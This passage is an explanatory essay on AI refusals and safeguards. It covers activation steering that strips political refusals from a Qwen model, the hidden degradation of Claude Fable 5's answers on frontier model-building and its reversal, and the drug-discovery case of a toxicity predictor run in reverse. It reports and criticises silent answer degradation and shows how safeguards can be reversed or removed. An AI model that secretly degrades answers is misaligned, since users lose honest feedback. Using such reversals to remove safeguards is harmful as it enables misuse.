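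Political and safety refusals seem to be at least partly separable. *Refusal Steering* (2025) adjusted the activations of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model without retraining it. Political refusals fell from 92.35% to 23.82%, and the model still scored 99% for safety on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The same method can add refusals on a chosen topic, so a censor could use it too.

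Companies continue to release models with censorship removed. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Interpretic AI measured political censorship in Qwen3.8-27B and published a version without it on 31 October. By 1 November, nobody outside the company had replicated its measurements. A customer would also want measurements of the model's other safeguards.

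Naseh and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of refusal by calling a refusal "global" if other developers' models share it and "local" if it reflects one developer's policies. This is a useful first filter, but it measures only how common a refusal is. If every company agreed to avoid a political subject, the refusal would become global without becoming any more justified, and the first company to refuse something dangerous would appear to be censoring it. By this definition, some of the safeguards that Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 were local.

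### Protecting a company's lead

One of Fable 5's classifiers looked for distillation, in which a rival fine-tunes its own model on Fable 5's answers. When the classifier flagged a request, the system visibly fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, as it did for cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic treated requests for help with building frontier language models differently. If someone asked about designing AI chips, for example, or the systems that train the largest models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the passage from the system card, the technical document published with the model. The methods listed are altering the prompt, steering the activations and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes LoRA. A model using safe completions also withholds part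 of an answer, but it tells the user that it is doing so.

The company said the restriction was for safety, because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. It added that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing them technically would avoid helping those most willing to break them. The company estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

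Hiding a block has a technical advantage that the critics mostly didn't discuss. An attacker who can see that a request was blocked can keep rewording it until it gets through. Hiding the block removes this feedback, so the provider can target a narrower range of requests.

Honest users lose the same feedback. Ready (2026) runs a small travel app with a ranking model he trained himself. He explains in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that if Claude gave him bad advice about the model, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden rule had applied. Suppose 5% of answers are poor anyway and the safeguard spoils another 0.03%. Then about one poor answer in 170 is due to the safeguard. For somebody whose work triggers it 20% of the time, the share is about five in six, and neither user knows which case is theirs. These rates are invented,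 apart from Anthropic's 0.03%, but they show why a low average didn't reassure people who train models for a living.

According to *Behold Mythos!*, policy analyst Dean Ball called the hidden limit "shockingly hostile". Interconnects asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology, and saw the limit as market entrenchment presented as safety. Constantin (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5 curbs* that Anthropic aimed the limits at Chinese labs but that the fiercest backlash came from Western researchers.

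Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Developers who reach the model through their own software would also receive a reason. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed this but wanted the whole category dropped. *Behold Mythos!* objects to the category even when users are notified, and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software on Windows.

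The change fixed the worst part, because a user who sees the fallback can complain or take the work to another company. It doesn't settle whether the limit exists for safety or for profit, since the same classifier would serve both purposes. Either way, Anthropic gains a lead over its rivals, and academics who study model training lose access to the best tool. If safety is the main reason, Anthropic could offer verified researchers looser limits, as it does for security teams.

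### A toxicity predictor in reverse

Drug companies use software to generate new molecules and a second model to predict their toxicity. The second model works rather like a guard classifier, steering the search away from toxic molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes how a small American company made its software favour toxicity instead, as a thought experiment for a conference on chemical and biological weapons. In less than six hours, the software generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic.

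Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in preference training likewise trains a language model to favour the answers it was meant to reject. The more accurately a model can recognise what to avoid, the better it can help someone find it.

The researchers did not make any of the molecules. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and an attacker would still have to produce the substance, which is difficult. The result is therefore good evidence that the reversal is easy, but much weaker evidence about how close anyone is to a new weapon.

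Urbina and colleagues recommended that developers keep sensitive models behind an interface they control, so they can decide who uses the models and how. They also wanted a code of conduct for companies, a hotline for reporting suspected misuse to the authorities, and ethics training for science students. Controlled access is the strongest of these measures, but it doesn't restrict tools that people have already downloaded. The case for ethics training rests partly on the researchers' own experience, since they had worked in drug discovery for years and admitted that they had never considered how somebody might misuse their models.
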